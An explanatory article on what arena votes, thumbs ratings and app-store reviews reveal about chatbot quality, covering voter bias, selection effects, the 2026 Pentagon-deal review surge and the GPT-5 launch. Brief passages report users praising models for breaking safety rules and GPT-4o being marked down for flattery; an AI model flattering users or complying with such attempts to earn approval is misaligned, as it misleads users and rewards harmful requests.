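A small group of regular voters casts a large share of Arena's votes. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of network addresses supplied 22% of the votes on unchanged models. Even if several people share some of those addresses, the ranking still gives a lot of weight to votes from a few addresses.

Rankings also depend on which questions visitors ask. Jung and colleagues ranked models separately for 53 types of question in their 2025 data. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Claude might have ranked first on an arena used by accountants. Some questions are tests that circulate among AI enthusiasts. For example, visitors asked 205 times, with small changes of wording, how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry".

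Voters who write in different languages also seem to prefer different models. Moondra and colleagues used about 89,000 votes with a winner, in 116 languages, to rate models separately for every language and language family with at least 50 votes. Grok 4 was among the top five models overall but came last of 52 for the Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

The separate rankings fitted the votes much better than the overall ranking, but part of that improvement is automatic. A ranking of 52 models based on 50 votes has about as many adjustable scores as votes, so it will fit almost any pattern. Moondra and colleagues found less agreement within random groups of votes, which supports the idea that language has a real effect if those groups were equally small. They also exaggerate how close the leading models are, saying that a 50-point gap gives the first model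 a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, when on Arena's scale it gives 57%.

The same model can rank very differently on two arenas. GPT-5 took first place when it entered Arena's text ranking in August 2025. On Showdown, with style control, its rank fell as reasoning effort rose, from 14th at low effort to 19th at medium and 21st at high. Scale AI suspected that casual conversations might not suit the model, and paid people to write questions specifically to compare models. GPT-5 still lost most of its battles against 11 of 12 rivals.

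Scale AI's analysis of GPT-5 doesn't break down the votes by country, age or profession, so it's unclear whether Showdown's users have different tastes or just ask different things. Slow or dense answers may put people off in a chat. Whatever the reason, one arena's ranking doesn't show what users in general think.

An arena can reduce this problem by choosing its voters. Prolific, which recruits research participants, balances the American and British raters on its HUMAINE leaderboard by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. These raters' preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first, as it did on Arena for much of 2025, and it tied for first in Showdown's rankings without style control. For this model, who voted seems to have mattered less than whether the leaderboard adjusted for style.

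Voters' politics might affect rankings too, but the evidence is thin. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 questions about political or historical disputes, such as the status of Taiwan. Only 6% of the answers took a side. Voters preferred these answers to ones that presented several views in 54% of 81 decisive votes, which is indistinguishable from an even split. The Chinese model Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on these questions than overall and took a side in about 30% of a small sample. Since taking a side didn't generally reduce an answer's chance of winning, voters may have disliked the side Kimi K2 took, or its answers may have been worse in other ways.

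### A domestic model in first place

The French Ministry of Culture runs a blind arena, compar:IA, mainly for French speakers. Mistral Medium 3.1 topped its first public ranking in autumn 2025, though the model never led Arena's overall ranking. French voters might have been loyal to Mistral as a French company, the model might write better French, or the ranking method might have favoured it.

Loyalty can affect a blind vote only if people recognise the model or guess its nationality. Mistral's style doesn't seem especially easy to spot. In the study of political analyses, Claude without special training identified 43.6% of Mistral's texts, compared with 79.1% of its own. French people who use Mistral's chatbot every day may do better. If just one voter in ten recognised Mistral and always chose it, an even contest would become 55 to 45, a gain of about 35 rating points.

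Language quality is at least as plausible an explanation, since Arena's rankings also seem to vary by language and its visitors haven't chosen a national site. Votes from French speakers in Belgium, Switzerland and Quebec would help test this, because those voters have less reason to be loyal to a French company. If they liked Mistral as much as voters in France did, the quality of its French would be the better explanation. This test isn't possible with the Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used, which include the language of each question but nothing about the voter.

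The ranking method could also explain why a model comes first. A model's rank depends on which rivals take part, and a company's cheap, fast model is a much weaker opponent than its best one. Rank also depends on whether the leaderboard controls for style, an adjustment that moved Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11 places on Showdown. If Mistral's answers were longer or more heavily formatted than its rivals', the same adjustment might shrink its lead.

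No published test seems to separate these explanations. The ministry could ask voters to guess the company after each vote. If Mistral won just as often among voters who couldn't tell, loyalty would be a poor explanation. For now, Mistral's first place shows that compar:IA users liked its answers to their questions. That's useful to a French office choosing a chatbot, but it isn't evidence of patriotism or evidence that Mistral is the best model for anyone else.

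### How firmly people hold their preferences

A vote records a preference at one moment, and people may hardly remember it a minute later. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited online. They read conversations with an AI, chose the better of two replies and then explained their choice. In four cases per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen.

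People failed to notice the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had already found it with photographs of faces. One of Wu's participants had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The reply swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

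The design made the swaps hard to catch. The page showed only one reply, with no letter to identify it, so participants had to remember which text they had picked. About 40% showed some sign of noticing, for example by describing the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The conversations also came from an old set of training data and did not involve the participants' own questions. Even without swaps, their choices matched the existing labels in the data only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Arena's voters write their own questions and probably care more about the answers.

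Someone who forgets a choice by the next page may still have had a good reason for it. But the participants' explanations are poor evidence of why they voted that way, since most could defend the opposite choice just as easily. If an arena asks voters for their reasons, some of the answers will probably be unreliable in the same way.

### Votes and correct answers

Maths questions allow a more direct check on votes, because an answer is either right or wrong. Jung and colleagues found 2,773 questions with a definite answer in the 2025 Arena data and had two AI models mark the replies. They kept the 2,143 questions on which the models agreed. Both replies were correct for 67% of these, and only one was correct for 23%.

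When only one reply was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. Otherwise, they picked the wrong reply or didn't name a winner. They tended to go wrong on complicated formulas and on precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. The true figure may be lower, since the questions on which the AI markers disagreed were probably harder for voters too.

A 74% win rate corresponds to a lead of at least 180 points on Arena's scale. A famous name that turned an even split into 60 to 40 would add only about 70, so voters clearly reward correct answers when they can choose between a right answer and a wrong one.

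Voters often saw two correct replies, and when they did, they still picked a winner 56% of the time. These preferences between two right answers made up about 38% of all votes on these questions, while votes for the only correct reply made up about 17%.

Those preferences can be sensible. A student may want every step of a solution, while an engineer may want only the result. When both replies were right, the winners were concise about half the time and gave extra explanation almost as often. Tastes that differ from person to person partly cancel out over thousands of votes, but those most voters share raise the ratings of models that satisfy them, just as correct answers do. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model that gave concise, clearly structured answers, came first in the voters' maths ranking and fourth in accuracy.

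## Who presses thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and when

People visit an arena to vote, but most people who open ChatGPT or Claude want an answer and never rate it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a company collects therefore come from a small and unusual share of chatbot use.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and 800 of them satisfy the person who asked. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the company gets 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. The chatbot's approval rate is then 44%, although 80% of its answers were satisfactory.

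More generally, if dissatisfied users are k times as likely to press a button as satisfied ones, then

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (satisfied / dissatisfied) / k

In the example, k is 5, so four satisfactory answers for every unsatisfactory one produce 0.8 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. A company can still compare two versions of its chatbot if k stays the same. If an update raises the share of satisfactory answers from 80% to 85%, approval rises from 44% to 53%, which exaggerates the improvement but is in the right direction.

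Users' beliefs can change k. If users become angry with the company and 8% of the dissatisfied ones start pressing thumbs-down, the original chatbot's approval falls to 33% even though its answers haven't changed.

### How often people rate answers

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, the developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%. The researchers think developers have little reason to interrupt their work to press a button.

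People rated messages much more often on the website of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users liked 4.0% of the larger model's messages and disliked another 3.0%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports on 227,000 conversations from the same project. In ordinary conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, or about 5% in total. Overall, 19% of conversations contained at least one rating and 31% of users gave at least one, so the feedback rate depends on whether it is counted by message, conversation or user.

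*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the usual feedback rate at 0.5% to 5%. It cites *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which is a document inventors publish to stop others from patenting an idea. The abstract of the cited work describes a method and gives no feedback rates, and Morandi is an author of both works. The range is plausible, since the Google rate and one of the BlenderBot rates fall inside it, but it shouldn't count as an independent measurement. Meta AI's rate of about 0.1% is below this range, though it covers only hearts.

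Morandi and Viswanathan also cite that document's example of an unnamed chatbot with 34% approval and a "recovered" true quality of 83%. By the formula above, its dissatisfied users would have been about 9.5 times as likely to rate as its satisfied ones. But "recovered" suggests that the 83% came from a correction for selection. If so, it can't be evidence that the correction works.

Dissatisfied users may not always be much more likely to rate than satisfied ones. Users liked 4.0% of BlenderBot's messages and disliked 3.0%. If dissatisfied users had been five times as likely to press a button, those rates would imply that 87% of its messages satisfied people, which seems high for a chatbot from 2022.

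### Who rates, and what the buttons let them say

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey, mostly of people who had given ChatGPT feedback, 63% of respondents were men and more than three quarters were under 35. This doesn't show that young men press the buttons more than other users, because the researchers recruited partly on forums for programmers and most of ChatGPT's early users were men. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimate from first names that men made up about 80% of active users in the first few months.

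The design of the buttons affects what users report. In 2023 ChatGPT's comment box included tick-boxes about whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. BlenderBot asked people who pressed thumbs-down to choose a reason, such as "off topic", "nonsensical" or "rude". None of these reasons concerned the user's expectations. Someone who disliked an answer because a rival chatbot had given them a better one the day before could say so in a comment, but it was quicker to tick a fault in the answer.

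Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons encourage quick, frequent comments on performance and discourage discussion among users. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI also sought broader feedback through a contest for written reports of risks and harms, which ran until the end of 2022 and gave winners $500 in credits. Such a contest attracts people willing to write a report, which takes much longer than pressing a button.

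*Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers to giving chatbots feedback and tests FeedbackGPT, an interface meant to lower them so that users can give more detailed feedback. Developers would learn more about each problem from better comments, but still only from people willing to write them.

Users who do rate messages often disagree with outsiders about them. When Meta showed rated BlenderBot messages to paid reviewers, the reviewers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. In the remaining cases, the user may have made a mistake, but the reviewers also had to guess what the user had wanted from the conversation.

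### Correcting for the missing ratings

Pollsters have a similar problem when some groups answer surveys more often than others, and they solve it by weighting each group by its share of the population. Morandi and Viswanathan adapt this method to chatbots. Software sorts all conversations, rated or not, into topics. A statistical model then estimates the approval rate within each topic and averages these rates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. If coding supplies 60% of the ratings but only 20% of the conversations, it counts for 20% of the average.

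Dissatisfied users may still rate more often within a topic, and weighting can't correct this. For each topic, the company has two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users press a button. The 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down in the example fit 800 satisfactory answers if satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%. They also fit 400 satisfactory answers if those rates are 2% and about 1.7%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down.

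Morandi and Viswanathan start by assuming that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, though their model lets both numbers vary somewhat. In the example, a ratio of 2.5 turns 44% approval into an estimated 67% satisfaction. Ratios from 1.4 to 4.6, which are within one standard deviation of the starting assumption, give estimates from 53% to 79%.

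The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had graded. They counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and used a program to simulate which answers would get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Estimate | Share of satisfactory answers |
| --- | --- |
| True share, by GPT-4's grades | 62.5% |
| Raw approval | 26.2% |
| Weighted by topic | 36.4% |
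| Weighted by topic, with assumed response rates | 54.8% |

The last estimate had a margin of error from 38% to 72%. The margin included the true share in all 50 further runs of the simulation.

This success depended on simulated users behaving roughly as the method assumes. Dissatisfied users were typically about three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, close to the assumed ratio of 2.5. When the researchers removed this difference, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points, while the raw approval rate was off by only 2.5 points. Users in the main simulation also rated 17% of answers, a far higher share than for the chatbots above. Every simulated rating matched GPT-4's grade, so no simulated user liked a wrong answer or marked down a good one because they had expected more.

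According to Morandi and Viswanathan, a company can set the assumptions once and reuse them for later models, as long as the buttons don't change. But a scandal or a big launch could change who rates even if the buttons stay the same. The researchers recommend having people grade a small random sample of conversations as a check. This would be safer than relying on the old assumptions, because the result wouldn't depend on who pressed a button.

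### Satisfaction in ChatGPT conversations

To gauge user satisfaction, Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They had GPT-5 label one exchange in each as good, bad or unknown, depending on whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. For example, "Thanks, that worked" would count as good and "that's wrong" as bad.

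Excluding unknowns, the share of good exchanges rose from about 75% in late 2024 to over 80% by mid-2025. This could be consistent with the rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena, because the Arena study followed unchanged models while OpenAI kept improving its own. People could have become pickier while OpenAI's answers improved faster than their standards rose.

A change in what people asked for could also raise or lower the overall ratio, because the ratio differed a lot by topic. Self-expression, which includes chitchat, role play and personal reflection, had more than seven good exchanges for every bad one. Technical help had 2.7, and multimedia, mostly images, had 1.7. Over the year to July 2025, technical help fell from 12% of use to about 5%, while multimedia grew from 2% to just over 7%. Both have low ratios, so the effects of these two changes roughly cancel out.

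The gap between topics may reflect how people respond in different kinds of conversation, rather than ChatGPT being better at chatting than at programming. People say thank you more readily in a friendly conversation than after getting a spreadsheet formula, and someone who gets a picture often asks for changes, which can look like dissatisfaction. People who asked for information or advice also seemed more satisfied than people who asked ChatGPT to produce something. The thumbs ratings showed the same difference, so GPT-5's labels alone don't explain it.

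OpenAI compared the classifier's labels with users' thumbs and with human judgements of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. The human check was weak because, according to Thoughtful Technologist's blog post about the study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, it used only 149 conversations and the human readers' agreement with one another on this question had a kappa of 0.13. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. OpenAI kept the classifier's instructions secret, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The ratios are useful for spotting large differences, but they don't establish that 80% of ChatGPT's answers satisfied people.

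### Complaints and thanks in users' own words

Users give far more feedback in chat messages than through buttons. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the Google developers' messages, and it found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of them (about 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times the share that got a thumb. Developers have to write again to get a mistake fixed but can use a good answer without replying, so selection affects this feedback too. A third of the conversations ended after one message, which left no reaction to analyse.

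The sentiment labels matched human judgments 75% of the time in a check of 150 messages. Only 32 answers had both a thumb rating and a clear sentiment in the user's next message. For those answers, ratings and sentiment tended to agree, with a correlation of about 0.5. Developers who wrote more negative messages were slightly less likely to keep using the assistant.

Other researchers define feedback more broadly and include users' follow-up messages. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found feedback in 485 of 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn, and in 454 of 1,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the Chatbot Arena site. They counted rephrased questions and requests for missing detail as negative feedback, although someone who writes "could you also label the y-axis?" may be happy with the chart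 so far.

Praise can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In the Arena data, many of these prompts came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Developers who reward models for all praise would encourage them to comply with such requests. Thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI used in training the April 2025 GPT-4o update, could carry the same risk.

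### Whether complaints help to improve models

Liu and colleagues also tested complaints as training data. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 of them. Some replaced answers that users had complained about, and others replaced answers picked at random. For the answers with complaints, they gave GPT-4o mini either the question alone or both the question and the complaint.

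GPT-4 then graded the trained models on two tests: MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat, where higher is better:

| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, from the question alone | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
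| After a complaint, from the question alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| After a complaint, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that this teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when a question already states exactly what the user wants. They conclude that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

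Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that user feedback is a good signal and that AI judges miss the improvements it produces. They took 500 difficult questions with answers from OpenAI's o3 and had a language model plant an error in each answer in four different ways, such as by swapping cause and effect. They asked Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to improve the faulty answers, with or without feedback about the error. For part of this set, they also varied how much the feedback revealed.

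| Feedback given to the model | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down gives a developer about as much information as the comment "the answer is wrong". In this test, that comment helped, though much less than an explanation did. But the feedback in the test was always true, and real users sometimes press thumbs-down on a correct answer.

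A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions. Gemini 3 Flash fixed more errors with feedback, but the judge preferred its revisions without feedback 37.8% of the time and those with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. Many of these preferences could be reasonable, since both revisions had often fixed the error. But when only the revision with feedback had fixed it, the judge picked that revision just 54.6% of the time. For Qwen's revisions, the figure was 80.9%, presumably because a strong judge can more easily spot errors that a small model fails to fix.

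Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of them when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. Qwen resolved 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint had resolved it, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

These results are harder to interpret because the AI grader could see the complaint when it decided whether a revision had resolved it. A model given the complaint will do better on that test, even if the complaint is mistaken. The grader agreed well with people about the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly about the real complaints (0.24). The human reviewers also couldn't rule out that the revisions had introduced new mistakes, which would be a good reason for the judge to reject some of the revisions.

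The reply also doesn't show that Liu and colleagues were wrong about training, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models. A biased judge could explain some of the poor WildBench scores, but a general bias against feedback can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 graded both tests and gave the models trained with complaints higher scores on MT-Bench. Both findings could be right, since a complaint can help fix the answer it concerns and still be a poor guide to answering other people's questions.

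Many complaints apply only to the person who made them. Before their test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove feedback that shouldn't change the answer for everyone, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan when the user hadn't asked for that. The model removed about half of the feedback, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

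### Beliefs behind the thumbs

No published study appears to link people's earlier trust in a chatbot, experience or country to whether they choose thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ordinary use. The closest evidence is Cooper and Zafiroglu's finding that daily users are more likely to have used the thumbs buttons, but it concerns whether people rate at all. Nam and colleagues leave the effects of programming experience and familiarity with AI to future work.

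OpenAI has data that could test whether experience makes people harsher. Its records include the date each user first used ChatGPT, the country of the account and, for many users, an age range. Chatterji and colleagues used the dates to show how work-related use differs between early and late adopters, but they published satisfaction only by topic and type of request. They could compare people who joined in 2022 with people who joined in 2025 when both groups used the same model in the same month for the same kinds of task. If experience makes people harsher, the early users should express less satisfaction. The comparison would be imperfect because people who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks may have been more demanding from the start.

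A difference between countries would be even harder to interpret, because ChatGPT may write better English than Swahili, and people in some countries may thank a machine more readily than people in others.

OpenAI can't tell from usage records alone whether people trusted ChatGPT before they rated it, so it would have to ask them. It could survey a random sample of users about what they expect, then ask them to rate randomly chosen answers over the following weeks. Some would ignore the requests, but OpenAI would know who they were and what they had expected. It could also have experts grade the same answers. If two groups with different expectations gave different ratings to answers of the same quality, that would be good evidence that beliefs affect ratings.

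## How news and product launches move ratings

A company's usage records don't show what people believed before they rated an answer, but a news story can change many people's beliefs on a known day. If the chatbot stays the same that day and its ratings jump, the news is the likely cause. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an outside event, rather than an experimenter, changes the conditions. It is weaker evidence than a real experiment because people aren't randomly assigned to hear the news, and other things may change that day too.

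OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense in February 2026 comes close to the ideal case, because opinions of the company changed abruptly while ChatGPT's answers apparently didn't. The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is much harder to interpret, because OpenAI changed the model, raised expectations and took away the old models on the same day.

### ChatGPT's reviews after the Pentagon deal

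On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*. The United States attacked Iran the next day. Users called for a boycott over the Pentagon contract, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts at $200 million in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*.

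Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, published daily percentage changes in ChatGPT's reviews on Apple's App Store. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives a count only for Monday 2 March, but the counts for the other days can be calculated from the percentages.

| Date | One-star reviews, change from the day before | Implied number |
| --- | --- | --- |
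| Friday 27 February | not given | about 50 |
| Saturday 28 February | +775% | about 430 |
| Sunday 1 March | +100% | about 860 |
| Monday 2 March | +480% | over 5,000 |

News reports repeated the 775% rise, which amounts to only about 380 extra reviews. Monday's rise was more than ten times that number. By then the story had been in the news all weekend, and a campaign called QuitGPT was organising against the company. The campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had cancelled subscriptions, shared boycott messages or registered on its website, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. When people act together like this, 5,000 reviews are weaker evidence of public opinion than 5,000 independent reviews would be.

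Five-star reviews halved over the weekend and fell another 42% on Monday. Some people who would have given five stars may have given one instead, or not left a review. OpenAI may also have stopped asking users for ratings during the row, since Apple lets developers choose when to ask. An influx of protesters can't explain the drop, because extra one-star reviews don't remove five-star ones. The loss of satisfied users explains little of it, because the number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was only 2% lower than the week before.

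A surge of bad reviews can make headlines but barely change an app's overall score. The one-star reviews in the table total about 6,300 over three days. If an app already had a million ratings averaging 4.80, these would lower the average to about 4.78. The protest would be easy to miss in the average, even though the headlines might have led readers to think that most users had turned against ChatGPT.

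OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any change to ChatGPT's models that weekend. It had removed GPT-4o and some other models two weeks earlier, on 13 February, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The removal upset some users and could explain some of the usual bad reviews, but not a hundredfold rise between a Friday and a Monday. The next update, described in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (OpenAI, 2026), came on 3 March, after the jump. Reviews from later that week are harder to interpret because by then people were also rating a new model.

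Sensor Tower's report stops on 3 March, so it doesn't show how long the protest lasted. For *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) collected app-store reviews of six chatbots. Their ChatGPT reviews all date from May 2026 and average 3.86 stars, the third-highest score of the six. This suggests that one-star protests no longer dominated new reviews two months later. But the researchers collected most reviews from Google's store, kept only English ones of at least ten words, and had no figure for ChatGPT from before the deal.

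### Blind votes in the same weeks

Blind arena ratings of OpenAI's models hardly moved. In February the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-5.2-chat-latest, scored 1,478 on Arena from about 2,300 votes, according to the website Aigazine. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, an undated copy of the leaderboard, lists the same model at 1,482 from about 10,000 votes, with a margin of error of 6 points. The copy must have been made after the deal, because it includes GPT-5.4, which Epoch AI dates to 5 March.

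Arena's rating pools all the votes a model has ever received, so a sudden loss of support shows up only partly. In this case, about three quarters of the votes came after the February score. For the pooled score to reach 1,482, those later votes must have been about as favourable as the early ones. If one voter in ten had recognised the model and always voted against it, the pooled score would have fallen by more than 20 points. Some of the later votes may predate the deal, so a small or brief drop remains possible.

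The model's rank fell from fifth in February to eighth on 8 April in MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). Arena's *March 2026* (2026) offers a better explanation than the Pentagon deal, since several new models had entered the top ten, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 High in sixth place. New entrants can push a model down three places even if it hasn't become worse or less popular.

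A stricter check would use only the votes from the two weeks before and after the deal. Arena's published leaderboard history is dated, so it would at least show the pooled scores at shorter intervals. Neither could detect a change in the ChatGPT app, because Arena tests models through the APIs that companies sell to developers, as mayerwin points out in *Arena AI Model ELO History*.

### Rating the company behind the app

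A one-star review over the deal can be reasonable, because the stars rate a product and many buyers care who gets their money. Someone can admire ChatGPT's answers and still give it one star because they don't want to fund a military contractor. They may also have a practical reason, since people tell chatbots about their health and finances and may want to stop if they no longer trust the company.

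A reviewer could still be wrong about the facts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that any intelligence-related use would need a separate contract, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. If that is true, anyone who gave one star because they thought the deal already covered such use was misinformed. But Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", which was roughly what many critics were saying.

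These reviews are nearly useless to someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT can explain a tax rule. The app got about 50 one-star reviews on the Friday and 5,000 on the Monday, though its answers were probably much the same on both days. A company that used the star ratings to check its model's quality would have looked for a fault that didn't exist.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had promised the company's "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet", according to VentureBeat. With the launch, OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. According to Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the presentation.

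Within hours of GPT-5's launch, users complained that it was cold and robotic, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers about a day later. Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. In October he promised a version that would behave more like GPT-4o, according to a timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

Some of the anger had little to do with GPT-5's personality. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by the blogger thezvi, lists other problems, including strict temporary limits on use that people thought were permanent. The router, a program that decides whether a question goes to a fast model or a slower one that reasons first, was also broken at launch, so a user could get a bad answer from "GPT-5" to a question the better version would have got right.

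There seems to be no published count of ChatGPT's star or thumbs ratings from that week, so the evidence comes from online posts. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where users wrote 4,898 posts in the week after the launch, about five times the usual rate. Of these, 27.2% contained at least one of three complaints: hatred of a model version, the removal of GPT-4o, or lost conversations.

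*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used a language model to classify posts from 20 Reddit forums as positive, neutral or negative. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. Part of this change reversed after GPT-5.1 came out. Reddit posters are more technical than most users and tend to write when they feel strongly, so these figures don't measure approval among users as a whole.

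### Two blind tests of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

An anonymous developer soon built a website where people could compare the two models without knowing which was which. Visitors chose between pairs of answers over 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had preferred. A slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". This made the test blind but also removed some of what people were arguing about, so a user who missed GPT-4o's long answers and emoji-filled lists never saw them in the test.

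The posted results are also weak evidence because people choose whether to post, and a GPT-4o fan who turns out to prefer GPT-5 has a more surprising result to share than one who doesn't. Twenty rounds are also too few to establish one person's taste. Someone with no preference would get a 10–10 tie only 18% of the time, and would otherwise appear to have a favourite. thezvi picked GPT-5 11 times and GPT-4o 9 times, and often found the two answers essentially the same. Someone choosing by coin toss would pick GPT-5 at least 11 times out of 20 in 41% of tests.

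Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, ran a more careful comparison. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations in which two unnamed models answered the same prompts, which the evaluators wrote themselves. The models kept their usual style. GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% tied.

Surge AI calls GPT-4o's lead a clear preference, but chance could explain it. GPT-4o won 52.7% of the roughly 774 comparisons that weren't ties, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true figure could be 50%. A 52.7% win rate would be a lead of about 19 points on Arena's scale. The prompts also favoured GPT-4o, because Surge AI asked for sensitive advice, venting and casual chat, and left out science and advanced reasoning.

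The two tests picked different winners, but their results are largely compatible because both found people close to evenly split. One test reduced the differences in style, and the other covered the topics where style matters most. Neither supports the claim that GPT-5 was much worse for most people. Arena's blind voters ranked GPT-5 first the same month, although they may have seen a stronger version than most ChatGPT users got.

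An even split can still hide strong preferences on both sides, and the unhappy users are more likely to write about theirs.

### Expectations, attachment and tone

People who disliked GPT-5 could have been disappointed after the hype, attached to GPT-4o, or less fond of the new model's style. All three reactions would lower its thumbs-up/down ratings, but only dislike of the style would have much effect in a blind test.

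Surge AI's evaluators noticed real differences in tone even though they didn't know which model they were judging. They marked GPT-4o down for flattery in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They found GPT-4o's language more natural and friendly, although they said both models sounded robotic more than half the time. One evaluator felt that GPT-4o had sensed the vulnerability in their question, while another wanted practical advice and found its emotional padding unnecessary. These reactions reflect the evaluators' tastes rather than their beliefs about OpenAI or GPT-5.

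In the forum that Dai and colleagues studied, at least 30.5% of the complaints after the launch involved emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship. OpenAI's usage study had put such conversations at about 2% of messages. Somebody who loses a confidant has more reason to protest than somebody who loses a tool for finding recipes, so the gap doesn't mean that the complaints were exaggerated. It does mean that the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many users a change affected.

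Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could be placed in up to two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
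| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

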